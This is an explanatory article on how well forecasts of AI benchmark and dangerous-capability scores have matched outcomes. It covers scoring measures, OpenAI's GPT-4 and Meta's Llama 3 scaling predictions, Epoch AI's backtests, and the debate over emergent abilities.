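# How well forecasts of AI benchmark and dangerous-capability test results have done

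## What is forecast and how forecasts are scored

An AI capability forecast is a numerical prediction of what AI systems will be able to do, usually a score on a named test. Since 2021, AI developers, academic researchers, expert panels and online crowds have published such forecasts. Many of the forecast dates have passed, so anyone can compare the predictions with the results. A fair comparison requires defining some terms first, because people forecast several different things and the same error can look trivial on one scale and serious on another.

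Most of the forecasts concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, consists of 500 problems that programmers reported in real Python software, and a system's score is the percentage it resolves. Some benchmarks use other scales. RE-Bench is a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, explains that a score of 0 on RE-Bench stands for the performance of the starting code and 1 for that of human experts, and that a good enough system can score above 1.

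A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could help cause serious harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) gives deception, cyber offence and weapons design as examples of dangerous capabilities, and warns that developers could unintentionally train a model that has them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) found that evaluators at the time mostly defined an unwanted behaviour and then tried to elicit it with improvised methods such as red-teaming (playing the attacker). Evaluators have since developed more methods, and some dangerous-capability evaluations are now benchmarks. Cybench, for example, scores systems on tasks from professional hacking competitions.

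### Four kinds of forecast

Surveys usually collect forecasts of a score at a date. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 40% today. A forecaster predicts that it will be 60% in twelve months, and it turns out to be 80%. The *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, includes a typical question about the best performance on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 31 December 2025.

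The forecaster could also have expressed the same belief by predicting when a score will be reached, in this case 60% in twelve months. The Metaculus list includes a date question too, though about something far vaguer than a benchmark: the year in which machines will do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Four people had answered it, and the site showed January 2033. Score questions make it much easier to build a track record, because they close on the day they name, while date questions can stay open for decades.

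Some people forecast a developer's declared risk level. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* describes a survey in which respondents estimated the chance that these ratings, before safeguards, would exceed those for o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model, by the end of 2025. A company's announcement settles such a question, so forecasters have to predict the company's decisions as well as the model's capabilities. Epoch AI found that respondents had weighed OpenAI's incentive to keep its ratings low. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped one of the four areas, persuasion, from the framework, which left the question about it without an answer.

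The remaining kind is a forecast of the result of a trial with human participants, such as an uplift trial, in which researchers compare people working with and without AI help. The outcome is the difference between the two groups, and it depends on who the participants are, how long they have and what the researchers ask them to do. If 10% of the unaided group and 15% of the aided group finish a task, the gain is five percentage points, or a relative increase of 50%. A forecaster who hasn't specified which of these measures they are predicting can claim to have been right if either one matches the forecast.

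### Best scores and elicitation

Forecasts about benchmarks usually predict the best score, meaning the highest credible result published by a given date. This score understates what AI systems can do if nobody runs the strongest model on the benchmark, or if a developer runs it but doesn't publish the result. The score can also be rough. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), a page by the organisers of the 2025 survey, listed a best RE-Bench score that covered five of the seven tasks and that the organisers had read off a graph by eye.

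Even a careful score is not a property of the model alone. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes the dependence out as an equation, here with some subscripts left off:

Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Y is the observed score and θ is the model's underlying ability. The letter p stands for the prompts and software around the model, r for the computing budget during the test, j for the judge or marking procedure, and ε for noise. The function h is specific to one version of one benchmark. Costa does not estimate any of this, and uses the equation only to show that a score can change because the model improved or because any of the other terms changed.

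Two of those terms, p and r, make up most of what evaluators call elicitation, the effort put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools and computing time. Elicitation matters most for dangerous capabilities, since testing with too little effort can make a risky model look harmless. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced models, has them match the elicitation that a malicious user could manage, including fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) if necessary. Forecasters predicting next year's best score therefore also have to predict how much effort people will put into elicitation.

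OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored about 25% on FrontierMath, while the highest score from Epoch AI's own runs was close to 18.7%. A forecaster who starts from OpenAI's score on a question that will be resolved using Epoch AI's score begins the year about six points too high.

A forecast question's resolution, the decision on what the outcome was, can also change. Epoch AI first took 66.3% as the 2025 outcome on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, and later corrected it to 72.6%. Outcomes on OSWorld are unusually hard to settle because its maintainers keep changing the benchmark (a July 2025 update altered most of the tasks) and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web data.

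New versions of a benchmark cause the same problem on a larger scale. METR also measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on two versions of its task set. A system with twice the time horizon of another on the old version tended to have about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from barely above 2 to about 2.6. Still, a forecast made in the old units could not be scored directly against the new results.

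### Before and after the fact

A registered prediction is a forecast written down before the result could be known. In a well-known case, OpenAI registered a prediction of GPT-4's score on coding problems before the model's training ended. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development, also registered its expectations for 2025 and then checked them, as it describes in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

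In a backtest, a researcher hides all data after some cut-off date, fits a method to the earlier data and compares its predictions with what came next. If the invented benchmark had stood at 20% two years ago and 30% a year ago, a researcher could test how well a line through those two points predicts today's 40%. One researcher can run hundreds of such tests in an afternoon, whereas a registered prediction takes a year to check. But the researcher has already seen the outcomes, which can bias the results even without cheating, for example if they tried three curves and kept the one that worked, or picked benchmarks on which progress happened to be smooth. Costa's remedy is to freeze the whole procedure beforehand, including the scoring rule.

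When someone says after a result is known that it was to be expected, that claim may be honest and even correct, but it cannot be scored as a forecast. It has no number or date, and people who would have predicted the opposite stay silent.

### Points and log-odds

The plainest measure of a miss is the signed error in percentage points:

error = outcome − forecast

On the invented benchmark this is 80 − 60 = +20. A positive sign means progress was faster than forecast. Averaging the misses over many questions without their signs gives the typical size of a miss, while averaging them with their signs shows whether forecasters tend to guess too high or too low.

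Points are easy to read and misleading near the ends of the scale. Going from 50% to 55% on a test means failing 45 tasks in a hundred where a system used to fail 50. Going from 94% to 99% also adds five points, but it removes five failures out of every six. The usual correction is to convert each score p into log-odds:

log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

In log-odds, a score of 50% becomes 0, higher scores are positive, lower scores are negative, and the scale has no upper or lower limit. In the example, the starting score of 40% becomes −0.41, the forecast of 60% becomes +0.41, and the actual result of 80% becomes +1.39. The forecaster therefore expected a gain of 0.81, and the actual gain was 1.79. That means the forecaster foresaw 45% of the progress in log-odds, compared with half in percentage points (20 out of 40). The error in log-odds is 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98.

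An error of 0.98 means that the odds of solving a task were 2.67 times what the forecast implied. In points, an error of exactly that size can look quite different:

| Forecast | Outcome | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.2% | 3.2 | 0.98 |
| 60% | 80% | 20 | 0.98 |
| 95% | 98.1% | 3.1 | 0.98 |
| 79% | 99% | 20 | 3.27 |

The three-point error in the 95% row is the most misleading, because the forecaster expected a failure rate of 5% and the actual rate was under 2%. Errors in points are also capped near the top of the scale. A forecast of 90% can be at most ten points too low, however fast the technology improves, so a run of small errors on nearly solved benchmarks is weak evidence of foresight.

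The argument for using log-odds as the correction comes from the statistics of exams. In the simplest model of a test, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty, so a given gain in ability adds the same amount to the log-odds whether the question is easy or hard. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, so the relation holds only roughly.

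Costa checked this on six systems that had scores on both MMLU, a multiple-choice examination in many subjects, and MMLU-Pro, its harder successor. If the gaps between systems carried over unchanged from one test to the other, a line fitted through the six would have a slope of 1. The slope was 0.98 in log-odds and 1.31 in plain percentages. This favours log-odds, but not by much, because a comparison of six systems could reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more, and the probit, another S-shaped scale, did almost as well at 1.04.

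Log-odds also have problems, especially near the top of the scale. On a test of 100 questions, one more correct answer raises the log-odds by 0.04 at 60% but by 0.70 at 98%, so a single lucky guess near the top can outweigh a year's trend. A perfect score has infinite log-odds. Faulty questions also distort the results by lowering the highest achievable score. If a tenth of the tasks on the invented benchmark had no correct answer, that ceiling would be 90%, and the three scores would be 44%, 67% and 89% of what is possible. Recalculated on that basis, the forecaster foresaw only 40% of the progress. Analysts seldom know the ceiling for certain. Epoch AI found that all the models it had run on SWE-bench Verified had together solved 87% of the problems, which suggests a practical limit but doesn't prove one.

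Neither scale applies to scores that are not percentages. For time horizons, the natural measure of error is a ratio. For example, if the forecast is two hours and the outcome is four hours, the forecast is off by one doubling.

### Early and late results

Any miss in a score is also a miss in time. When a result comes before the forecast said it would, it is an early result, and progress was faster than the forecaster thought. A late result is the reverse. On the invented benchmark, if the score climbed at a steady rate in log-odds, it passed the forecast level of 60% after

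12 months × 0.81 / 1.79 = 5.4 months

and so arrived about 6.6 months early. A steady rate in points would give 6 months. The choice of scale matters less here than it did for the size of the error.

If the outcome had been 50% instead of 80%, the gain would have been half the forecast gain. At that pace, the best score would take 24 months to reach 60%, twelve months longer than forecast. A result forecast for twelve months away can come at most twelve months early, but it can be late by any amount, and when the forecast comes due nobody yet knows how late it will be. Averages of months early and months late are therefore misleading. Comparing speeds avoids this problem. Progress ran at 2.2 times the forecast rate in the original example and at half the forecast rate in the slow one.

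The steady rate is a simplification, because best scores jump when a developer releases a new model. FrontierMath is the extreme example. Its best score rose from 2% to about 25% within a month or so of the benchmark's release, based on OpenAI's own figure for o3. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, this put the best score above the median forecast for the end of 2025 before 2024 had ended. Where dated results exist, looking up the day of the crossing is better than calculating it.

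### Percentiles and coverage

A forecast of 60% with no range around it doesn't reveal whether 80% would be a mild surprise or a shock. Many forecasters therefore state a whole distribution, and the outcome's percentile shows where the result fell in it:

percentile = 100 × (probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome or anything lower)

Two hypothetical forecasters, Ana and Ben, both give 60% as their median for the invented benchmark. Ana's 80% interval, the range she gives an 80% chance of containing the result, runs from 43% to 75%. Ben is less certain, and his runs from 27% to 86%. If both distributions are bell-shaped on the log-odds scale, the actual result of 80% falls at about the 97th percentile of Ana's forecast and the 82nd of Ben's. Both medians were 20 points too low, but only Ben's interval was wide enough to include the result.

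A single high percentile could be bad luck, but over many questions a well-calibrated forecaster's percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. A cluster near the top means that progress has repeatedly been faster than forecast.

Coverage is a coarser version of the same test:

coverage = (intervals that contained the outcome) / (all intervals)

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's intervals, and for 80% intervals it should be about 80%. Lower coverage suggests overconfidence, while higher coverage suggests the intervals were wider than necessary. Small samples make coverage less reliable. With ten questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals will contain six or fewer of the outcomes about one time in eight. Forecasters can also raise their coverage by widening their intervals, since an interval from 0 to 100% always contains the outcome, so coverage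 should be reported along with interval width.

Surveys often compute coverage differently, as the share of respondents whose intervals contain the outcome of a single question. Epoch AI did this for the 2025 survey and found that, on each of the five benchmark questions, between 70% and 87% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the outcome. Those figures are close to 80%, but they rest on only five outcomes, despite the hundreds of intervals. Everyone answering a question forecasts the same result, so one surprise can make most of their intervals miss.

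### Yes/no questions

Questions about declared risk levels, or about whether a score will pass some threshold, have a yes or a no for an answer, and forecasters reply with a probability. The standard measure is the Brier score. For n questions with stated probabilities p and outcomes o, where o is 1 for yes and 0 for no, it is

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. (An older version of the formula gives values twice as large.)

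Suppose Ana and Ben are asked whether the best score on the invented benchmark will reach 70%. Based on their distributions, Ana should say 21% and Ben 34%. The answer turns out to be yes, so Ana scores (0.21 − 1)² = 0.62 and Ben 0.44. Ben did better than Ana, but both did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50%. Had the threshold been 60%, both would have said 50% and scored 0.25. The choice of threshold can therefore determine whether a group of forecasters looks bad.

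The Brier score, for which lower is better, rewards honest forecasts. If an event has a true probability q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. However, the score distinguishes only weakly between small probabilities. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% scores 0.98 and one who gave it 10% scores 0.81, although the second thought it ten times as likely. This is a shortcoming for forecasts of dangerous capabilities, where an early warning may begin as a small probability.

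### Why warning time matters

Many safety plans have the form "when a model can do X, have protection Y in place". Such a plan works only if Y is ready in time, and Y may be slow to build. Suppose a developer sets the danger line at 60% on the invented benchmark and needs nine months to build the protection. Trusting the forecast, it starts work in month three. The model crosses the line after 5.4 months, when less than a third of the work is done, and the developer goes without the protection for over half a year. If the model had instead crossed the line later than forecast by the same margin, the error would have cost money and somewhat delayed useful products.

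Developers try to avoid this by watching for precursors, weaker skills that should appear before the dangerous ones. To do this, they have to forecast how long the gap between the two will be. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that if the gap is shorter than expected, the dangerous skill arrives before the next scheduled test. The two could also arrive together.

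European policy now explicitly relies on such forecasts. Under the European Commission's code of practice chapter, developers who sign the code define risk tiers by what a model can do, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must state their assumptions. If they can foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable, they must act before going further. Signatories have also discussed with the Commission how to combine their estimates into an industry-wide one, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

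The chapter also requires signatories to keep a safety margin that reflects, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". That history is short for dangerous capabilities. *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that there may be few generations of models before they become dangerous, which leaves little time to establish a track record. Ordinary benchmarks have produced far more forecasts with known outcomes, so most evidence about the likely size of the errors has to come from them.

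## Developers' predictions from small training runs

A developer usually trains its largest language model in a single run that is too expensive to repeat easily. Developers therefore first train a series of much smaller models in the same way and extrapolate from their results. *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls such experiments ubiquitous, though developers mostly use them for engineering choices such as which data to train on. A few developers have also used them to forecast scores on named tests. The best-known forecast is OpenAI's for GPT-4, which the company described in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) when it released the model.

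### GPT-4's loss

Developers are best at predicting the loss, which measures how badly a model guesses text. In the main phase of training, called pretraining, a language model repeatedly guesses the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss falls predictably as models, data and computing power grow. OpenAI used a version of their law:

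L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the final loss and C is the training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOPs). The constant c is the irreducible loss, which more compute can't remove because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. OpenAI estimated the constants from models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute.

An invented example shows how the extrapolation works. Suppose three small models use a hundred-millionth, a millionth and a ten-thousandth of the large model's compute, and finish with losses of 2.30, 1.80 and 1.50. The first hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.50 and the next lowered it by 0.30, which is 60% as much. Under the law, every further hundredfold increase brings 60% of the previous reduction. The large model is two such increases away, so the forecast is

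1.50 − 0.18 − 0.108 ≈ 1.21

If compute grew forever, the loss would settle at 1.05, which is the value of c.

OpenAI made its prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run started and, by its own account, used no partial results from the run. It measured the loss on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI calls the prediction highly accurate and shows the match on a graph, but does not state how large the error was.

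A curve this clean depends on training every small model well. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites an earlier survey that found scaling laws hard to reproduce, and unreliable when derived from small models. But in its own experiments, with rigorous tuning, the laws held even for models with a few million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), although extrapolating from them still requires care.

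### From loss to working code

A loss of 1.21 doesn't tell anyone what a model can do. OpenAI therefore also tried to predict results on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems in Python. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that this relationship held approximately:

−E[log(pass rate)] = α·C^(−k)

E stands for the average over a set of problems, and α and k are positive constants. This time the small models used at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute.

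The curve is smooth because it uses the logarithm of the pass rate. A model has to get a long series of tokens right to write a working program, so its chance of success is roughly the product of its chances on each token. For a program of 50 tokens, a 90% chance per token gives a pass rate of 0.5%, a 95% chance gives 8% and a 99% chance gives 61%. This looks like a sudden jump on a graph of pass rates, which is why some researchers attribute apparent jumps in ability to the choice of metric. The logarithms of the same pass rates rise much more steadily, from −5.3 to −2.6 to −0.5.

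Taking logarithms also turns the product into a sum, in which each term is minus the loss on one token. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) use this in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* to derive a formula much like OpenAI's. They assume that the losses on all tokens of the correct answer fall towards zero as power laws with the same exponent, which makes minus the log pass rate a power law too. Real programs satisfy these assumptions only roughly, since a problem can have many correct solutions. A bigger model also occasionally does worse than a smaller one on a single problem, but averaging over problems removes this irregularity.

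The extrapolation itself takes one line of arithmetic. In this invented example, the large model's compute is 1, and the last column converts the average logarithm back into a pass rate:

| Compute | −E[log(pass rate)] | Typical pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 4.00 | 1.8% |
| 1/10,000 | 2.83 | 5.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 2.00 | 14% |
| 1 (forecast) | 0.71 | 49% |

The values in the middle column halve with every hundredfold increase in compute, so k is about 0.15. The forecast is then 2.00 × 1,000^(−0.15) = 0.71. A straight line through the last two measured pass rates would have given a forecast of only 36%.

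Small measurement errors grow when extrapolated this far. If the typical pass rate of the model at 1/1,000 had been 11% instead of 14%, a curve through that point and the one at 1/100,000 would give a forecast of 41%. A measurement error of about three points would therefore shift the forecast by about eight points.

The typical pass rate in the table is a geometric mean. It is lower than the usual HumanEval score, which is an ordinary average, whenever some problems are harder than others. A model that passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of 30%. OpenAI's published curve isn't a forecast of GPT-4's ordinary HumanEval score, which was 67%.

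### The problems OpenAI left out

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single problem that a small model never solves makes the whole average minus infinity. OpenAI therefore analyzed only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts. It excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them.

The graph in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* covers only the third-easiest group, for which OpenAI calls its predictions very accurate. OpenAI says the other five predictions did almost as well. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 scored below the forecast. OpenAI doesn't say how large any of these errors were or explain the exception. The forecast for the easiest group may have been too high because the formula has no equivalent of the irreducible loss, so it implies that pass rates will approach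 100% with enough compute. A few ambiguous problems or faulty tests would keep the real rate lower.

For dangerous capabilities, the 15 excluded problems matter more than the inaccurate prediction on the easy ones. A developer who wants warning of a new dangerous skill usually needs forecasts for tasks that small models never complete, and this method can't predict performance on those tasks.

Hu and colleagues tried to extend the method to such tasks by having a model attempt each problem until it succeeded, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts, which let them measure pass rates as low as one in 100,000. With these measurements they predicted the HumanEval performance of a model with 2.4 billion parameters and reported a deviation of 0.05%. However, that model was only 1.6 times the size of another model in the series, a far shorter extrapolation than OpenAI's. On several other tasks,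 performance accelerated faster than the formula allows, so forecasts based on it would have been too low.

OpenAI also included an example in which extrapolating from smaller models would have predicted the wrong direction of change. The task, Hindsight Neglect, was a winner of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which bigger models do worse. It asks whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds. Good bets always win and bad bets always lose in the worked examples, but not in the test question, so a model that has learned to judge by the outcome answers wrongly. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

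### What outsiders could check

OpenAI says it registered its HumanEval predictions before training finished and used only information available before training began. Outsiders cannot verify this because they learned of the predictions and the results at the same time.

Outsiders also can't redo OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's HumanEval performance. OpenAI's graphs show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and the company withheld the model's size, training compute, data and training method. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that competition was the main reason for the secrecy. People with access to GPT-4 could run HumanEval on it, but they couldn't refit the forecasting curve without the smaller models.

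It is also unclear how many other tests OpenAI tried to predict. The company says only that it predicted "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance, so it may have published only its successes. Backtests have the same selection problem.

### An outsider's forecast of GPT-4

About a month before GPT-4's release, a blogger used public information to forecast its score on the multiple-choice examination MMLU. The post, *GPT-4 Predictions*, sets out the method in full. The blogger began by guessing that OpenAI would use 2,000 to 15,000 graphics processors for one to six months, which gave a median of 5.6 × 10^24 FLOPs, about 18 times the compute behind GPT-3. That budget suggested a model with 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens of training data. A formula that DeepMind had published in 2022 then gave the loss as the sum of an irreducible part, a penalty for the model's limited size and a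 penalty for its limited data:

1.69 + 0.06 + 0.12 = 1.87

To turn this loss into a score, the blogger drew a straight line through the losses and MMLU scores (27.3% to 69.3%) of five earlier models. This gave a predicted score of 79.4%, according to the blogger's later review, although a copy of the original post gives 78.9%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

The blogger calculated an error of 8.1% and considered the forecast fairly accurate. A commenter objected that the failure rate was the better measure near the top of the scale. The forecast implied that GPT-4 would get about 20% of the questions wrong, about 50% more than the 13.6% it actually got wrong. The log-odds support the commenter, since on that scale the forecast missed by 0.50 and predicted only about a third of GPT-4's improvement over the previous best score of 75.2%.

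The blogger's error probably came more from underestimating GPT-4's compute than from the crude method. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 used about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOPs, roughly four times the blogger's figure. With that estimate, and the extra compute split evenly between a bigger model and more data, the blogger's method gives about 87%. This calculation uses hindsight, and its close match to the actual score could be partly luck. The straight line also can't hold much further, since it reaches 100% at a loss of 1.77, which a big enough model could achieve under the same formula.

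OpenAI knew how much compute the model's training would take, but its report contains no forecast for MMLU. Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from scaling trends because they depend on more than the probability a model gives to the correct answer. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the probability that models give to the wrong options. A model that gives the right answer a 40% chance will choose it if the other three options have 20% each, but not if one of them has 50%.

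### Meta's forecast for Llama 3

Meta did forecast a multiple-choice test for its largest Llama 3 model, as it describes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The test was ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. Meta made the prediction in two steps:

1. It fitted a straight line between training compute and the loss on the correct answers. The small models in this fit had used between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOPs.
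2. It fitted an S-shaped curve between that loss and the share of questions answered correctly. Here it added the older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small models but had different training data.

The flagship model used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, or 3,800 times the compute of the largest runs in the first step. The second step required much less extrapolation, because the biggest Llama 2 model used about a fiftieth of the flagship's compute. Without the Llama 2 models, Meta would have had to estimate the upper part of the S-curve from models that were all far weaker than the flagship.

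Meta called the forecast quite accurate and said it "only slightly underestimates" the result, but gave no figure for the miss. It was easy to get close on ARC-Challenge because scores were already near the maximum. GPT-4 had scored 96.3%, and the fine-tuned version of Llama 3's flagship scored 96.9%. If Meta had forecast 95% for that version, it would have missed by only 1.9 points, but by 0.50 in log-odds, the same as the blogger's seven-point miss on MMLU. Meta's graph therefore shows that the method works, but not how well it would do on a test where larger misses were possible.

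Meta says the method lets it predict a score before pretraining starts, but it doesn't claim to have registered this forecast. Meta used a similar method to choose its training data, so developers have a reason to make such forecasts even if they never publish them.

### Developers' practice since 2023

OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that it planned to register predictions "across various capabilities" before training large models, and hoped others would do the same. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said it was expanding its work on methods to give society better guidance about future systems.

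The clearest public example from 2025 or 2026 comes from Marin, a much smaller developer that publishes its code, data, experiments and mistakes as it works. In 2026 it released Delphi, a family of models built to test scaling laws. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team registered a forecast of the final loss of its largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion parameters and was trained with 10^23 FLOPs. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the training run and came within 0.2% of the actual loss.

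That is very close, though percentage errors in loss always look small because much of the loss is irreducible. The error's effect on a benchmark score is a better test. On the blogger's straight line relating loss to MMLU score, an error of 0.2% in a loss of 1.87 would change the predicted score by less than one point. If Marin's accuracy is typical, most of the error in a capability forecast will come from converting loss into a score.

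Marin registered another forecast for a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active at a time. Liang (2026) reported in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team had predicted a loss of 2.252 and that the actual loss was lower. This forecast is easier to check than OpenAI's because Marin registered it before launching the run.

Both of these forecasts concern loss. Marin also forecasts scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a two-step method similar to Meta's, but it describes only the loss forecast as "pre-registered". Marin warns that below about 10^21 FLOPs, scores on hard metrics stay near chance even while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. OpenAI excluded its 15 hardest problems for the same reason.

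Commercial developers have published related work that stops short of a registered capability forecast. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a paper by Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues on Apple's research site, proposes predicting benchmark accuracy directly from the training budget, without first predicting the loss. Other developers could use this method for registered forecasts. The AI company Magic came closer to a registered forecast in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, where it extended a fitted curve beyond its largest run. Outsiders could eventually check that projection, but it is for the loss on mathematics problems, not a benchmark score.

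OpenAI's 2023 plan doesn't appear to have become common practice. Public, registered benchmark forecasts from OpenAI or any other frontier developer in 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. Developers may have made such forecasts privately, or published one in a long technical document that few people have read. Marin's results alone can't substitute for frontier developers' forecasts, because its largest runs used about 1/380 as much compute as Llama 3's flagship model did in 2024.

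Forecasts from small pretraining runs also cover less of what determines a model's abilities than they did for GPT-4. In 2023, OpenAI attributed GPT-4's exam performance mainly to pretraining and found that later fine-tuning with human feedback didn't improve it. Developers have since improved models a lot through reinforcement learning after pretraining and by letting them reason for longer before they answer, and forecasts based only on pretraining don't include these gains.

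## Backtests of scaling fits on held-out models

OpenAI and Meta each published forecasts for a test they had chosen themselves. Backtests can cover many more tests. Backtests of scaling fits hold out the scores of the strongest existing models, and repeating them across dozens of tasks also identifies the tasks where the fits fail.

### Epoch AI's backtest on BIG-Bench

David Owen ran such a backtest for Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). He gathered scores from 11 model architectures at 36 different sizes, covering a 100,000-fold range of training compute. The scores came from MMLU and from BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied language tasks. The method had three steps:

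1. Estimate each model's loss from its number of parameters and its amount of training data, using a published scaling law.
2. Convert the loss into "scaled compute", the compute that would have produced the same loss with the best balance of model size and data. This puts a small model with a lot of training and a big model with little training on the same axis.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to the scores of the weaker models and read off the predictions for the stronger ones.

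For whole benchmarks, the predictions missed by 6 percentage points on average when extrapolated to ten times the compute of the fitted models. The same 6-point miss is larger in log-odds near the top of the scale, at 0.98 between 90% and 96% compared with 0.24 between 50% and 56%. Owen's errors also grew with the distance extrapolated, and one generation of models has sometimes increased compute more than tenfold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used roughly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3.

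Individual tasks were harder to predict. The fits did better than chance and better than predicting each task's average score, and the error was below 10% for over half of the tasks. But the error on some tasks was far larger than typical, and multiple-choice tasks were especially common among these.

Averaging explains much of why forecasts have smaller errors for a whole benchmark than for its individual tasks. If forecasts for 25 tasks are each off by 15 points in random directions, the forecast of their average is off by only about 3, though it would be off by 15 if all the errors went in the same direction. Averaging doesn't help a safety team predict when models will gain one particular dangerous capability, so the error on single tasks is a better guide to how far off the team's forecast might be.

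Epoch AI also found that the method works only if models have already made some progress on the benchmark. If every fitted model scores close to chance, curves that rise sharply soon and curves that do so much later fit the data equally well. The forecast was uncertain even for BIG-Bench as a whole, where progress was well under way. It put human-level performance, a score of 80%, at around 6 × 10^25 FLOPs of scaled compute, with about a 90% chance of reaching it by 5 × 10^26, about eight times as much.

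### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

Scores on some tasks are hard to predict because they stay near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climb steeply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that extrapolating from the smaller models can't predict it. If that were true of dangerous abilities, scaling fits would give no warning of them.

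Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the jumps come mostly from the way researchers score the answers. The arithmetic is the same as for the program of 50 tokens above. If a task takes L independent steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and only a perfect answer earns credit,

task success = p^L

For tasks of ten and a hundred steps, this gives:

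| Success per step | Ten-step task | Hundred-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | under 0.0001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |

Someone who tested the first three models only on the hundred-step task would probably see three scores of zero, conclude that the models had learned nothing, and then be surprised by the fourth model's score.

The same formula magnifies forecasting errors, so a very good forecast of per-step success can produce a poor forecast of success on the whole task, which is what people care about. If a forecaster expects 95% success per step and the true figure is 97%, the forecast for the ten-step task is 60% and the outcome is 74%, a miss of 14 points. On the hundred-step task, the forecast is 0.6% and the outcome is 4.8%, so the model succeeds about eight times as often as expected.

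Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, using arithmetic problems such as adding two four-digit numbers. The models' scores jumped when only a fully correct answer counted, but rose smoothly when the same answers were scored by how many digits would have to change to make them right. Larger test sets also showed that the small models' true success rates were above chance. A test of 100 questions can easily miss a success rate of 0.1%, so part of the apparent jump came from having too few questions. The explanation also fitted most of the jumps that other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, more than 92% of which appeared under two scoring rules, multiple choice and exact match.

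The formula is only an approximation. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the steps aren't really independent, and a model working through a long task can also correct its mistakes. If it notices every failed step and gets one more try with the same chance of success, an 80% success rate per step becomes 96%. Success on the ten-step task is then 66%, instead of the 11% a forecaster would predict from first attempts alone.

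Other researchers doubt that the metric explains every jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had already looked at three BIG-Bench tasks on which models write out their answers, and found the jump under every available metric, including those that give partial credit. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) rejects the claim that the jumps disappear when the metric changes, and lists tasks, such as modular arithmetic, on which progress remains unpredictable.

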